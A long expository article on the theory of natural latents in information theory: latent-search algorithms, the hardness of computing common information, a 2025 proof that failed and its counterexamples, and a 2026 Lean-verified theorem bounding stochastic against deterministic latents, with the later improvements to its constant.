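LatentSearch, an algorithm from Kocaoglu, Shakkottai and colleagues (2018), in *Entropic Latent Variable Discovery*, looks for a latent that explains the dependence between X and Y while having little entropy. It minimizes

I(X;Y|Λ) + βH(Λ).

The algorithm starts with a random P(Λ|X,Y), calculates P(Λ|X), P(Λ|Y) and P(Λ) from it, and then replaces P(λ|x,y) with

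P(λ|x) P(λ|y) / P(λ)^(1−β),

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. It repeats this update many times. Kocaoglu and colleagues proved that the points where the updates stop changing anything are the stationary points of the objective. For β = 1 they also proved that the algorithm converges to a local minimum or a saddle point.

However, β = 1 is useless for finding common structure. For any latent, I(X;Y) is at most I(X;Y|Λ) + H(Λ), and the constant latent attains this bound, so no other latent can do better. Smaller values of β give better results. Among the three latents in the first table of errors for the birds, the kind is best when β is between 0.046 and 0.86. Below that range, keeping the sex as well is worth the extra entropy.

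The objective also penalizes entropy that is harmless in a natural latent. For the bitstrings that share their first k bits, LatentSearch gives the exact latent a penalty of βk.

Kocaoglu and colleagues instead wanted to tell whether two variables are related only through a hidden common cause or whether one also affects the other directly. They infer a common cause if a simple latent accounts for the whole dependence. In simulations with twenty values per variable, they ran the algorithm from 40 random starts and kept the lowest-entropy latent among those with a mediation error of at most 0.001. This distinguished the two cases well when the true latent had less than about 3 bits of entropy. On census data, their method recovered almost the same network of relations as a standard algorithm, but the result depended heavily on the entropy threshold.

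The common entropy is the smallest possible H(Λ) when the mediation error must be exactly zero. Bruno and Vaccaro (2026) proved in *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute* that both quantities are NP-hard to compute. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find either one for every table.

Bruno and Vaccaro's proof uses the fact that X and Y are independent given any value of a latent with no mediation error, so the cells that can occur with that value form a complete rectangle of rows and columns. For Wyner's quantity, they construct tables in which every row has d equally likely cells and zeros elsewhere. In these tables, a copy of X is the best latent unless there is a complete rectangle with more than d cells. Deciding whether such a rectangle exists was already known to be NP-complete, so even deciding whether anything beats a copy is hard. The result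 still holds for tables with no zeros.

Efficient approximation algorithms may still exist, because Bruno and Vaccaro rule out only those that always get within 1/(2N) of the common entropy, where N is the number of positive cells. For a table with 1,000 such cells, that is 0.0005 bits, and a somewhat larger error would be acceptable for most purposes.

### Common information from images

These algorithms need a table of probabilities, which is out of the question when each observation is an image. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022), in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, train neural networks on pairs of images instead. Two encoders each split their image's description into a common part and a private part, and a decoder reconstructs both images. The training objective adds three kinds of cost:

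- the reconstruction error;
- the KL divergence between the common parts that the two encoders produce for the same pair;
- the amount of information in each part, with a higher price for the private parts, so that the network has a reason to put shared information in the common part.

If the second loss term is zero, both images lead to the same beliefs about the common part, which is the exact redundancy condition. Kleinman and colleagues prove that the method then recovers the largest such latent if the networks can represent any function and training finds the optimum. The theorem applies when the weight on common information is zero and the weight on private information is below 1. Their main experiments used weights of 0.1 and 10, so the theorem doesn't cover those results.

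In one experiment, two pictures of a simple object shared its shape, size and viewing angle but had independent colours. The common part held 1.98 of the 2 bits about shape, 2.73 of the 3 bits about size, 3.83 of the 3.91 bits about the angle, and essentially nothing about the colours. These pictures are an example of the exact case, with separate blocks. The bird reports have no separate blocks, so what a network learned from them would depend on how heavily training penalizes small disagreements.

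The method is also better at finding the shared factors than at measuring how much information they contain. In this experiment, the network's own measure of the information in the common part was 15 bits, but the images shared about 8.9 bits. Kleinman and colleagues explain that this measure is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the common information, and they use a separate estimator to get a lower bound.

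Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, review the wider family of methods that look for features on which two views agree, including neural network versions. They warn that agreement alone is weak evidence of a common factor, because flexible enough transformations can produce agreement between views that share nothing concrete.

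## The 2025 proof and the step that failed

The clustering methods did not guarantee that a good stochastic latent always leads to a good deterministic one. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved this when they published *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* on 22 August 2025 and closed the bounty. They argued that if some latent has all three stochastic errors within ε, then another latent, a function of only one of the two observations, has all three deterministic errors within 9ε.

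The proof first redraws the latent using only one observation, so that one redundancy condition holds exactly. The next step is to find a latent with the best possible trade-off among its errors and merge that latent's values. In October 2025, Gillen and Harwood found a mistake in the redrawing step.

### Redrawing the latent

Take a stochastic latent Λ, forget its value, and draw a new one, Λ′, from P(Λ|Y). The new joint distribution is

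P(X=x, Y=y, Λ′=λ) = P(x,y) P(λ|y).

The draw doesn't use X, so I(Λ′;X|Y) is exactly zero. We would also expect the other two errors to stay small. If X adds little information about Λ once Y is known, then P(Λ|Y) is usually close to P(Λ|X,Y), and the new joint distribution should be close to the old one.

In the bathroom example, redrawing the temperature from the skin gives a variable that matches the skin 95% of the time. The errors, in bits, change as follows:

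| Latent | I(X;Y\|Λ) | I(Λ;X\|Y) | I(Λ;Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Redrawn temperature | 0.119 | 0 | 0.286 |

The largest error grows by a factor of 1.7. A lemma in Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) was supposed to show that this factor is never more than 9. It stated that if both redundancy errors of Λ are at most ε, and every combination of values has positive probability, then I(Λ′;Y|X) is at most 9ε.

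The same lemma was meant to cover the mediation error. Instead of redrawing Λ, keep Y and Λ and redraw X from P(X|Y). The result is the same joint distribution, because

P(y,λ) P(x|y) = P(x,y) P(λ|y).

X now serves as the latent, with Y and Λ as its two observations. Its redundancy errors, I(X;Λ|Y) and I(X;Y|Λ), are both at most ε by assumption. The lemma then bounds the new I(X;Y|Λ), the mediation error, by 9ε as well.

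### Where the 9 came from

Wentworth and Lorell's proof of the lemma went like this:

1. Make the errors tiny. Report the latent's value with probability p, and otherwise report a blank. The blank is equally likely whatever X and Y are, so it carries no information, and every error shrinks by exactly the factor p. Ratios between errors don't change. A bound that holds for all tiny errors therefore holds for errors of any size.
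2. Replace divergences with distances. When Q is close to P, D(P‖Q) is approximately 2Σ(√P − √Q)², using natural logarithms. This is twice the squared Hellinger distance, which is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the square roots of the probabilities.
3. Go from P(Λ|Y) to P(Λ|X,Y), from there to P(Λ|X), and finally to P(Λ′|X). The first two moves have a root-mean-square length of at most √(ε/2) each, because of the two redundancy conditions. So does the last one, because P(Λ|X) and P(Λ′|X) are averages of P(Λ|X,Y) and P(Λ|Y) over Y, and averaging cannot push distributions further apart. The whole path is at most 3√(ε/2) long, and twice its square is 9ε.

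Numerical searches seemed to support this. The largest new error that Wentworth and Lorell found was about four times the sum of the two old ones, or at most 8ε. When they added the mediation error to that sum, the ratio fell to about 1. They hoped to reduce the 9 to a 4 by shortening the path by one move.

### Merging values at no cost

The second half of the proof starts from Λ′ and improves it. A latent is Pareto-optimal if no other latent lowers one of its errors without raising another. Some Pareto-optimal latent is at least as good as Λ′ on all three errors, so its error I(Λ;X|Y) must also be zero.

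To describe such latents, Wentworth and Lorell minimized a weighted sum,

J = a·I(X;Y|Λ) + b·I(Λ;Y|X) + c·I(Λ;X|Y),

with weights that are not negative and not all zero. In general this method can miss Pareto-optimal points, namely those in a dent in the boundary. The set of achievable errors has no dents, because mixing latents by a recorded coin flip makes it convex, so every Pareto-optimal latent minimizes J for some choice of weights.

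The table P(x,y) is fixed, so the quantities to choose are the probabilities P(λ|x,y). They must add up to 1 for each pair and can't be negative. With a multiplier for each constraint, the Lagrangian is

J + Σ ν(x,y) [Σ P(λ|x,y) − 1] − Σ μ(x,y,λ) P(λ|x,y),

where the inner sum runs over λ. The multiplier μ is zero wherever P(λ|x,y) is positive. Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by P(x,y) gives, for every value λ that is possible given x and y,

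a log [P(λ|x,y) P(λ) / (P(λ|x) P(λ|y))] + b log [P(λ|x,y) / P(λ|x)] + c log [P(λ|x,y) / P(λ|y)] = t(x,y).

The term t(x,y) collects everything that doesn't depend on λ.

Exact redundancy means that P(λ|x,y) = P(λ|y). The last logarithm is then zero, and the condition becomes

a log [P(λ) / P(λ|x)] + b log [P(λ|y) / P(λ|x)] = t(x,y).

Now take two values, λ₁ and λ₂, that are both possible given the same y, so that their supports overlap. Subtracting one equation from the other removes t(x,y) and leaves

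(a + b) log [P(λ₁|x) / P(λ₂|x)] = a log [P(λ₁) / P(λ₂)] + b log [P(λ₁|y) / P(λ₂|y)].

There is no x on the right-hand side. If all probabilities are positive, this y can occur with every x, so the equation holds for every x. P(λ₁|x) is therefore the same multiple of P(λ₂|x) throughout. Multiplying by P(x) and summing shows that the multiple is P(λ₁)/P(λ₂), and Bayes' rule turns this into

P(x|λ₁) = P(x|λ₂).

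The two values give the same distribution over X, so we can merge them without increasing any error. Merging never increases the redundancy errors. When I(Λ;X|Y) is zero, the mediation error equals I(X;Y) − I(X;Λ), and this merge doesn't change I(X;Λ).

Once we have merged every pair of latent values with overlapping supports, each y is compatible with only one value of the merged latent Γ, so H(Γ|Y) = 0. Because Y determines Γ, H(Γ|X) equals the redundancy error I(Γ;Y|X). Both this error and the mediation error were supposed to be at most 9ε.

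Wentworth and Lorell assumed that all probabilities were positive, mainly for convenience, and expected that a longer proof could avoid this assumption. The assumption rules out exact latents other than noise, because those latents require the probability table to split into separate blocks, with zeros everywhere else.

The argument shows only that a suitable Pareto-optimal latent exists, not how to reach it. In the example of the mirror and the goose pimples, Wentworth guessed that the merged latent would be roughly whether the temperature is low enough to fog the mirror.

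### Small errors with large ratios

Harwood and Gillen were trying to improve the factor of 9. After working through the proof for about 20 hours, they found that the blanking trick and the Hellinger approximation are incompatible.

The approximation requires the ratio P/Q to be close to 1 in every cell. Blanking makes the probabilities of all the other values small, but it multiplies P and Q by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't move. Suppose that P gives some value the probability zu and Q gives it zv, and the rest of the probability goes to the blank. As z shrinks, with natural logarithms,

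D(P‖Q) ≈ z (u ln(u/v) − u + v), whereas 2Σ(√P − √Q)² ≈ 2z (√u − √v)².

The divergence and the approximation are both proportional to z, so the ratio of the divergence to the approximation depends only on u/v. This ratio is close to 1 when u and v are nearly equal. It is 2.2 when u is 100 times v and 6.4 when u is a million times v, and it has no upper limit.

A small divergence guarantees a small Hellinger distance, so the approximation causes no serious problem at the start of the path. The last line of the proof is invalid because it infers a small divergence from a small Hellinger distance. The proof therefore establishes only a lemma about Hellinger distances.

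The lemma itself is also false. Gillen posted a table for which redrawing produces an error more than ten times the larger of the two original redundancy errors. In another example, the error after redrawing was more than 9.77 times the largest of the three original errors (the two redundancy errors and the mediation error) and 3.39 times their sum.

These tables put nearly all the probability on one outcome, which makes them hard to handle accurately with ordinary computer arithmetic. Gillen spent a full day looking for a numerical error before beginning to doubt the proof. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own searches and had dismissed them as numerical errors. Calculations at much higher precision showed that they were not.

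Wentworth and Lorell then strengthened the counterexample to the lemma by letting its smallest probabilities go to zero. The ratio still depended on one free parameter, which could make it arbitrarily large. One of their test cases used a probability of 10⁻⁹⁰. They estimated a more than 80% chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

### Two smoke alarms

A simpler probability table shows what goes wrong. Two smoke alarms each go off on a given day with a tiny probability m. When one goes off, the other has a 50% chance of going off too. X and Y indicate whether the first and second alarms go off, and Λ indicates whether both do.

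Hearing one alarm leaves one bit of uncertainty about Λ, and knowing that one alarm was silent leaves none, so each redundancy error is m bits. The mediation error is about 0.36m², which is negligible.

If we redraw Λ from the second alarm, Λ′ is "no" on days when that alarm is silent, and "yes" or "no" with equal probability when it goes off. On a fraction m/4 of all days, Λ′ is now "yes" although the first alarm was silent, which never happened with Λ. Someone who knows only that the first alarm was silent gives this "yes" a probability of about m/4, while someone who also knows that the second alarm went off gives it a probability of one half. Their surprise differs by about log₂(2/m) bits, which grows without limit as m approaches 0.

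The table gives the errors as multiples of m, which is the largest error of Λ.

| m | I(Λ′;Y\|X) | I(X;Y\|Λ′) | Error of the constant | Error of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3.2 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5.7 | 4.7 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10.6 | 9.6 | 19.2 | 22.2 |
| 10⁻⁹⁰ | 75.4 | 74.4 | 148.7 | 151.7 |

At one in a trillion, redrawing breaks the bound of 9 for both the redundancy error and the mediation error. The example has a few zero probabilities, which the lemma excludes, but we can replace them with positive ones small enough that the figures barely change.

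The last two columns disprove the theorem of August 2025 as well as the lemma, at least in the form in which Wentworth and Lorell stated it, with a latent that depends on one observation. An alarm has only two states, so a function of one alarm is either a constant or a copy. At one in a million, both already have an error of more than 9m. The ratios keep growing, so the theorem would still be false with a larger constant.

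This example is consistent with the bounty conjecture because Λ is a function of the two alarms together, and its deterministic errors are the same as its stochastic ones. But any valid proof has to allow functions of both observations, and the 2025 method never produces such a function.

The mistake also affected Wentworth and Lorell's paper of September 2025. They had rewritten it around deterministic latents because the proof seemed to show that this lost no generality, and they later added a note that the proof had "a fatal flaw". The paper's results about deterministic latents didn't depend on the proof. But until a valid proof followed in 2026, there was no assurance that wherever a good stochastic latent exists, there is also a deterministic one to which those results apply.

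### What remains of the merging argument

Gillen and Harwood's objection doesn't affect the merging argument, but the bathroom example shows that this argument has a gap too. The redrawn temperature has a mediation error of 0.119 bits and redundancy errors of 0.286 bits and zero. The argument implies that some function of the skin should do at least as well on all three. The only candidates are a constant, which has a mediation error of 0.547 bits, and a copy of the skin, which has a redundancy error of 0.453 bits, so neither is good enough.

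The step fails because the weights a and b might both be zero. Convexity guarantees only that a Pareto-optimal latent minimizes J for some a, b and c. If a and b are zero, all the weight is on the error that has already vanished, so every latent that satisfies the redundancy condition exactly minimizes J. The first-order condition then reduces to 0 = 0 and implies nothing about the predictions of λ₁ and λ₂.

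This happens often. If we let a latent drawn from Y depend slightly on X as well, I(Λ;X|Y) typically rises with the square of the change, while the other errors can fall in proportion to it. In that case, a small enough change lowers the objective however large c is, so the latent can't be a minimum for any positive a or b.

One might instead hold I(Λ;X|Y) at zero and minimize only the other two errors. Up to a constant, the objective is then

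b·I(Λ;Y) − (a + b)·I(Λ;X).

This is the original information bottleneck with Y as the input, and its solutions are usually not deterministic. The first-order condition holds only on average over x, so the step that separated x from y no longer applies.

The merging argument is valid for a latent that has an exact redundancy condition and minimizes J with a + b > 0, provided that the table has no zeros. Unfortunately, only trivial latents meet these conditions:

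- If b is positive, making an impossible value of Λ very slightly possible lowers I(Λ;Y|X) at an unlimited rate. At a minimum, every value must therefore be possible for every pair, all the supports overlap, and everything merges into a constant.
- If b is zero and a is positive, a copy of Y makes J zero. Any other minimum must also have zero mediation error, so it can merge only those values of Y that make the same prediction about X.

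If the strings share their first k bits, except that each shared bit has a tiny chance of differing, the table has no zeros. The shared bits are still a far better latent than a constant or a copy.

Wentworth wrote in reply to a commenter that Pareto-optimal latents don't always have the merging property, and that numerical optimization had often produced latents without it. Wentworth and Lorell had found the property by assuming that one redundancy error was zero, which simplified the first-order conditions. At the time, they wrongly believed they had already proved that they could assume this without loss of generality.

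### Applying both redundancy conditions in turn

While looking for a repair, Wentworth and Lorell proved a different statement about redundancy, with some help from a language model. It concerns three modified versions of the true distribution P:

- Q(x,y,λ) = P(x,y) P(λ|x), which draws the latent from X alone;
- S(x,y,λ) = P(x,y) P(λ|y), which draws it from Y alone;
- R(x,y,λ) = P(x,y) Σ P(x′|y) P(λ|x′), summed over x′, which redraws X from Y and then draws the latent from the redrawn X.

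D(P‖Q) is the redundancy error I(Λ;Y|X), and D(P‖S) is I(Λ;X|Y). R is what we get by forcing the first redundancy condition on P and then the second on the result. The theorem is that the two changes together cost no more than the sum of their separate costs:

D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S).

To prove it, split the logarithm of P/R into log(P/S) + log(S/R). The average of the first part under P is D(P‖S). The second part depends only on y and λ, and P and S agree on how often each combination of y and λ occurs. Its average under P is therefore the same as its average under S, so

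D(P‖R) = D(P‖S) + D(S‖R).

It remains to show that D(S‖R) is at most D(P‖Q). Given y, the latent has distribution Σₓ P(x|y) P(λ|x,y) under S and Σₓ P(x|y) P(λ|x) under R. Both are averages over x with weights P(x|y). KL divergence is convex, so the divergence between these averages is at most the average divergence between P(λ|x,y) and P(λ|x). Averaging over y gives D(S‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q), which completes the proof.

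For the smoke alarms, D(P‖Q) and D(P‖S) are m each, and D(P‖R) is about 1.57m for any small m. The theorem holds easily here and the lemma fails, because they average over different distributions. D(P‖R) averages over days as they really occur, when Λ is never "yes" while an alarm is silent. The redundancy error of Λ′ averages over S, where such days do occur and add a lot to the error. So the theorem can't simply replace the lemma in the old proof.

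The same proof covers forcing one redundancy condition and then the mediation condition. If X again serves as the latent, the mediation condition becomes a redundancy condition, and the total error is at most I(X;Λ|Y) + I(X;Y|Λ). Wentworth and Lorell had also conjectured that, for arbitrary diagrams, forcing one factorization after another would produce an error of at most a fixed multiple of the separate errors, but Lorell refuted this numerically.

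In another attempt, Lorell kept the lemma but measured errors differently, and at the end of October 2025 proved that redrawing works for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. The average gives each outcome at least half the probability that either distribution gives it, so no outcome can add more than one bit of surprise, however improbable the other distribution makes it. The square root of this divergence also obeys the triangle inequality, so a path argument like the one in the original proof is valid. After redrawing, each error is at most five times the sum of the original three. This doesn't answer the bounty question, because the KL divergence can be much larger even when the Jensen–Shannon divergence is small.

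### Resampling to compute a latent

Wentworth and Lorell had used resampling before, to calculate a latent directly from the observations. Given observations X₁ to Xₙ, the method redraws each one from its distribution given all the others. The set of redrawn values, X′, is the latent. For example, if the observations are batches of rolls of one biased die, each new batch is rolled with a bias that is plausible given the other batches. Resampling keeps what the batches had in common and replaces the rest with noise.

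For this latent, small redundancy errors guarantee a small mediation error. Let O stand for all the observations other than Xᵢ. By construction, O has the same joint distribution with X′ᵢ as with Xᵢ, so

H(O|Xᵢ) = H(O|X′ᵢ) ≥ H(O|X′).

Subtracting H(O|Xᵢ,X′) from both ends gives

I(O;X′|Xᵢ) ≥ I(O;Xᵢ|X′).

The left side is a redundancy error of X′, and the right side is its mediation error for Xᵢ and the rest.

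Wentworth and Lorell also proved that, with at least three observations, X′ is never much worse than the best latent. If some latent has a mediation error of α and redundancy errors of at most β, the errors of X′ are at most 9α + 7β. This 9 is unrelated to the 9 in the lemma. They tested the method on 24 noisy measurements of one normally distributed quantity, with noise half as large as the quantity's spread. The true quantity had a redundancy error of 2.139 bits and no mediation error, while X′ had a redundancy error of 2.131 bits and a mediation error of 0.001 bits.

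The flaw in the lemma doesn't affect this result, because its proof uses no Taylor expansion and each step follows from the chain rule for mutual information. The proof relies on the fact that when a good latent exists for three observations, any one of them nearly screens off the other two from each other. The information that X₂ and X₃ still share given X₁ is at most α + β.

With two observations, there is no third one to use in this way, and the smoke alarm example shows that the method fails. Wentworth and Lorell had no proof for that case but expected the method to work there too. If we redraw each alarm from the other, the redundancy error is at least about ¼m log₂(1/m), compared with m for the latent that records whether both went off. When m is one in a trillion, the error is at least about ten times as large, and the ratio grows without limit as m shrinks.

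## The computer-checked theorem of 2026

The bounty question stayed open for another ten months after Gillen and Harwood found the flaw. On 11 August 2026 Lorell published a new proof, and a note at the top of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* now links to it. According to the new theorem, there is a number C such that, for every pair of observations X and Y with finitely many values, some function Γ of the pair satisfies

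I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C [ I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X) ]

for every latent Λ.

The left side is the deterministic total error of Γ, and the bracket on the right is the stochastic total error of Λ. The comparison constant is the smallest C for which the inequality holds. Lorell proved that it is at most 1771, and other contributors have since lowered the bound to below 7.

### The order of the quantifiers

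The statement fixes C before the distribution, so the same C has to work for every distribution. If each distribution could have its own C, the theorem would follow from the exact case. When the best stochastic total is positive, C could be the best deterministic total divided by it. When the best stochastic total is zero, the block label is an exact deterministic latent, and any C works.

A separate C for each table size would be a stronger result, but even that doesn't follow from the continuity of the region of tension. Continuity allows the ratio between the two errors to grow as both go to zero.

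Γ comes before Λ in the theorem, so one function has to satisfy the bound for every latent. This adds no difficulty, because a finite table has only finitely many functions, apart from relabelling, and the left side of the bound doesn't involve Λ. We can therefore take the function with the smallest total error and use it for every latent.

Lorell described the result as stronger in form than the original goal. The bounty assumed a latent whose three errors were each at most ε, while the theorem's bound uses their actual sum. For a latent with one error of 0.3 bits and two of zero, the bound is 0.3C instead of 0.9C. The theorem also allows zeros in the table, which the 2025 proof excluded, and it lets Γ depend on both observations, as the smoke alarm example requires.

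However, the constant was much weaker than the bounty required. A factor of 1,771 between totals guarantees only a factor of 5,313 between largest errors, and a factor of 7 guarantees a factor of 21.

### A proof written with language models

Lorell spent about a month trying different ways to get language models to find the proof and write it in Lean. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, according to the lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026). A theorem's statement and its proof are both written as code. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so a reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust whoever or whatever wrote the proof.

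The computer check matters because a plausible argument about this problem had already misled its authors. Lean would have required a proof of the false step in the 2025 argument, and none exists.

Another researcher had tried the same approach with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. After about two weeks, the model reported a similar theorem with a large constant. The researcher didn't trust the argument and told the model to formalize it. A week later the model had found and fixed flaws dozens of times and still had no complete proof, so the researcher gave up.

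Lorell published the Lean code without a prose version of the proof, joking that the argument wasn't fit for humans to read. When a reader asked why the problem had been so hard, Lorell didn't know and hadn't yet studied the proof in much detail.

### Checking the statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but the statement itself can be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of someone writing Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c and any n of at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this claim is false, but Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

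Nobody could prove that version, so someone would notice the mistake. A misstatement that happens to be true is harder to notice. For instance, if the code for Lorell's theorem had put C after the distribution, a valid proof might have contained only the exact case. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Xena counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main result.

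Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that a model translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument until it compiles, so the Lean proof can be valid while the written one is wrong. Lorell's theorem avoids this problem because it had no written proof to translate. Only the Lean statement has to match the intended one, and it uses nothing more advanced than finite probability distributions, entropy and mutual information.

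The best evidence that the formal statement matches the conjecture comes from a researcher who had separately formalized the conjecture by hand before Lorell's announcement. A small amount of connecting code derives the researcher's version from Lorell's files, so a mistake in the statement would have to appear in both versions. The researcher also ran the proof through Comparator, a tool that is harder to trick than Lean's ordinary check.

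A contributor later lowered the constant to 698. At a reader's request, Claude Opus 5 rebuilt the code from scratch and found no use of "sorry", the keyword that lets an unfinished proof compile, and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. It also found that the new bound was in a separate theorem, while the general theorem that other files would import still had the constant 1771.

### The tools in the proof

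The same review lists the main tools behind the bound of 698:

- The product marginal is the distribution P(x)P(y), which has the same row and column totals as the real table but makes X and Y independent. The mutual information is the KL divergence of the real table from this one.
- The bilinear form takes a function f of X and a function g of Y and returns Σ P(x,y) f(x) g(y), the average of their product. It is linear in f if we hold g fixed, and linear in g if we hold f fixed.
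- The maximal correlation, which Witsenhausen used to limit agreement between two observers, is the largest value of this form when f and g each have mean 0 and variance 1.
- Hölder's inequality bounds the average of a product by separate averages: E|fg| ≤ (E|f|^a)^(1/a) (E|g|^b)^(1/b), whenever a and b are greater than 1 and 1/a + 1/b = 1.

For the mirror and the skin, the maximal correlation is 0.81, whereas Hölder's inequality with a = b = 2 only bounds the form by 1 for such functions. Other exponents change how much the bound depends on rare, large values, and the redrawing lemma failed because of rare events.

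It makes sense that the list includes maximal correlation. If it is close to 1, some function of X nearly agrees with some function of Y, and dividing their range into pieces suggests a label that both observations nearly determine. The only such labels are nearly constant when maximal correlation is low, and a proof of the theorem has to show that stochastic latents can't do much better in that case. It isn't clear from the list how the tools combine to show this.

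### From 1771 to below 7

Once a proof existed, contributors quickly lowered the constant C. One contributor working with Claude Fable reached 698, and further Lean proofs reached 517 and then, by late August, 96. Another contributor then proved that C is less than 7. This contributor rewrote the whole argument as a single Lean proof, combining ideas from several people, and published it with a blueprint, a readable outline of the steps.

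A contributor proved a factor of 2 for observations that take only two values each, first on paper and then in Lean. Harwood and Gillen's searches had suggested something close to this.

Proving a lower bound on C requires a table, a stochastic latent for it, and an argument that every function of the pair does worse by at least the stated factor. The two-flip coin gives 1.818. Lorell's numerical tests repeatedly gave a slightly higher value, about 1.838, and Lorell guessed that the true constant was around 2. Commenters soon found tables with higher ratios of 1.938, 1.948 and 1.96, and one wondered whether the constant was exactly 2.

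A further example, an explicit distribution built on a circle of 30 points, shows that C is greater than 2. The proof is a computer calculation done outside Lean. It uses exact fractions and interval arithmetic, which keeps a guaranteed range around each number so that rounding can't affect the conclusion.

The comparison constant is therefore between 2 and 7. A factor of 2 is enough when each observation has two possible values, so the worst cases must have more than two values per observation. Harwood and Gillen searched three-by-three tables and found no sign of this.

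Long runs of coin flips gave a hint, since the deterministic total of the best grid is about twice the stochastic total of the noisy average of the two runs. If neighbouring points on the circle produce similar observations, as neighbouring biases do, then boundaries could explain the ratio there too. Cutting a circle into arcs always leaves some points next to a cut, while a stochastic latent can avoid sharp boundaries by blurring its values.

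### What the constant means in use

In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell planned to apply a result like this to data. The three stochastic conditions are symmetric in X, Y and Λ, since each error is the information that two of the variables share given the third. One can search a dataset for three measured variables, each of which nearly screens off the other two from each other. The theorem then guarantees a deterministic latent for any two of them.

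The theorem's guarantee is useful only if C times the stochastic total is below the error of the best trivial latent, so its usefulness depends on C.

Suppose three such variables have a stochastic total of 0.1 bits. With C = 96, the theorem bounds the deterministic total by 9.6 bits. The trivial bound is never more than half the entropy of X, so the theorem can improve on it only if X has more than 19.2 bits of entropy, which requires over 600,000 possible values. With C = 7, the bound is 0.7 bits, and X needs more than 1.4 bits of entropy. A factor of 2, which is not quite attainable, would lower these figures to 0.2 and 0.4 bits.

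Runs of flips of a coin with a continuous bias show the same effect. The noisy average has a stochastic total of 0.62 bits however long the runs are, while the best trivial latent, the constant, has an error of about ½ log₂ n − 1.10 bits. The table gives the run length, calculated from the formulas for long runs, at which the constant's error begins to exceed the theorem's guarantee.

| Factor | Guaranteed deterministic total, in bits | Flips needed per run |
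|---|---|---|
| 1771 | 1,103 | about 10⁶⁶⁴ |
| 96 | 60 | about 4 × 10³⁶ |
| 7 | 4.4 | about 1,900 |
| 2 | 1.2 | about 26 |

The theorem had no practical consequences for coins at 96, but at 7 it applies to runs that a person could flip. A grid still does much better, achieving 1.25 bits where the theorem guarantees 4.4.

A factor of 7 is still too large to help with Harwood's 32 coins with 200 flips per run. The four-bit latent there has a stochastic total of 0.81 bits, so the factor guarantees only a total of at most 5.7 bits, and the constant latent already achieves 2.87. For two flips of the two-flip coin, no valid factor can help, because the better of a copy and the constant latent is always within 1.82 times the best stochastic total, and the comparison constant is larger than 1.82.

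The theorem is most useful when the stochastic errors are very small compared with the shared information. In the four-by-four table with a stray probability of one in a thousand, the block label has a total error of about 0.010 bits. Multiplying this by the early constant of 96 gives 0.97 bits, which is more than the error of a copy of X, about 0.85 bits, so the early constant was uninformative even for a distribution that is almost exactly two blocks. Multiplying by 7 instead gives 0.07 bits, well below the error of a copy of X.

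### Holding the mediation error fixed

The contributor who reached 698 was unhappy that the theorem adds the errors together, which allows Γ to have a larger mediation error than Λ as long as the total isn't too large. The contributor would have preferred a version in which Γ's mediation error is no larger than Λ's and Γ's redundancy errors are at most some fixed multiple of Λ's.

That version is false. The counterexample, again from Claude Opus 5, uses two noisy copies of a fair bit. Let X and Y be fair bits that disagree with probability q. With probability s, the latent Λ reveals X, and otherwise it is blank. Whether it reveals X depends on a separate coin flip. Its errors are

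- I(X;Y|Λ) = (1 − s) I(X;Y), because the dependence remains whenever Λ is blank;
- I(Λ;X|Y) = s·h(q), because someone who knows Y learns h(q) bits when Λ reveals X;
- I(Λ;Y|X) = 0, because someone who knows X learns nothing about Y from Λ.

The constant function has a mediation error of I(X;Y), which is slightly too large for any positive s, so the stricter version excludes it. The redundancy errors of every other function of the two bits add up to at least h(q), by the argument with the square of four cells. The best permitted function therefore has 1/s times the redundancy error of Λ.

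For the mirror and the skin, with s = 0.01, the latent Λ has a mediation error of 0.5416 bits and a redundancy error of 0.0045 bits. The constant misses the limit by 0.0055 bits. The next best choice is a copy, whose redundancy error of 0.453 bits is about 100 times that of Λ. The sum of the errors barely distinguishes the constant from Λ, since the totals are 0.547 and 0.546 bits.

The abrupt switch in the two-flip example has the same cause. A coin flip can mix two stochastic latents in any proportion, but functions of X and Y have no such intermediate cases.

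This counterexample fails if Γ is allowed slightly more mediation error than Λ. If Γ's error may exceed Λ's by a fixed amount η, the constant becomes an allowed choice of Γ for small s, and the ratio in this family is at most I(X;Y)/η. If Γ's error may be up to C′ times Λ's, for some C′ > 1, the ratio in the family is at most C′/(C′ − 1). The comment left this multiplicative version open.

The identity of a nearly fair coin rules it out, however. This latent has zero mediation error, so any multiple of that error is also zero. A function of the two flips can have zero mediation error only if it incurs at least h(q) in redundancy errors. As the coin becomes fairer, the redundancy errors of its identity shrink towards zero while h(q) approaches 1 bit.

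| k | Redundancy errors of the coin's identity, total | Redundancy error of a copy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.286 | 0.954 | 3.3 |
| 0.45 | 0.0143 | 1.000 | 70 |
| 0.49 | 0.00058 | 1.000 | 1,700 |

The constant would be an excellent latent for such a coin. At k = 0.45 its only error is a mediation error of 0.00007 bits, but this is still larger than any finite multiple of zero.

The comment also suggested a weighted version as a way to strengthen the theorem. For a positive weight w, compare the smallest value of

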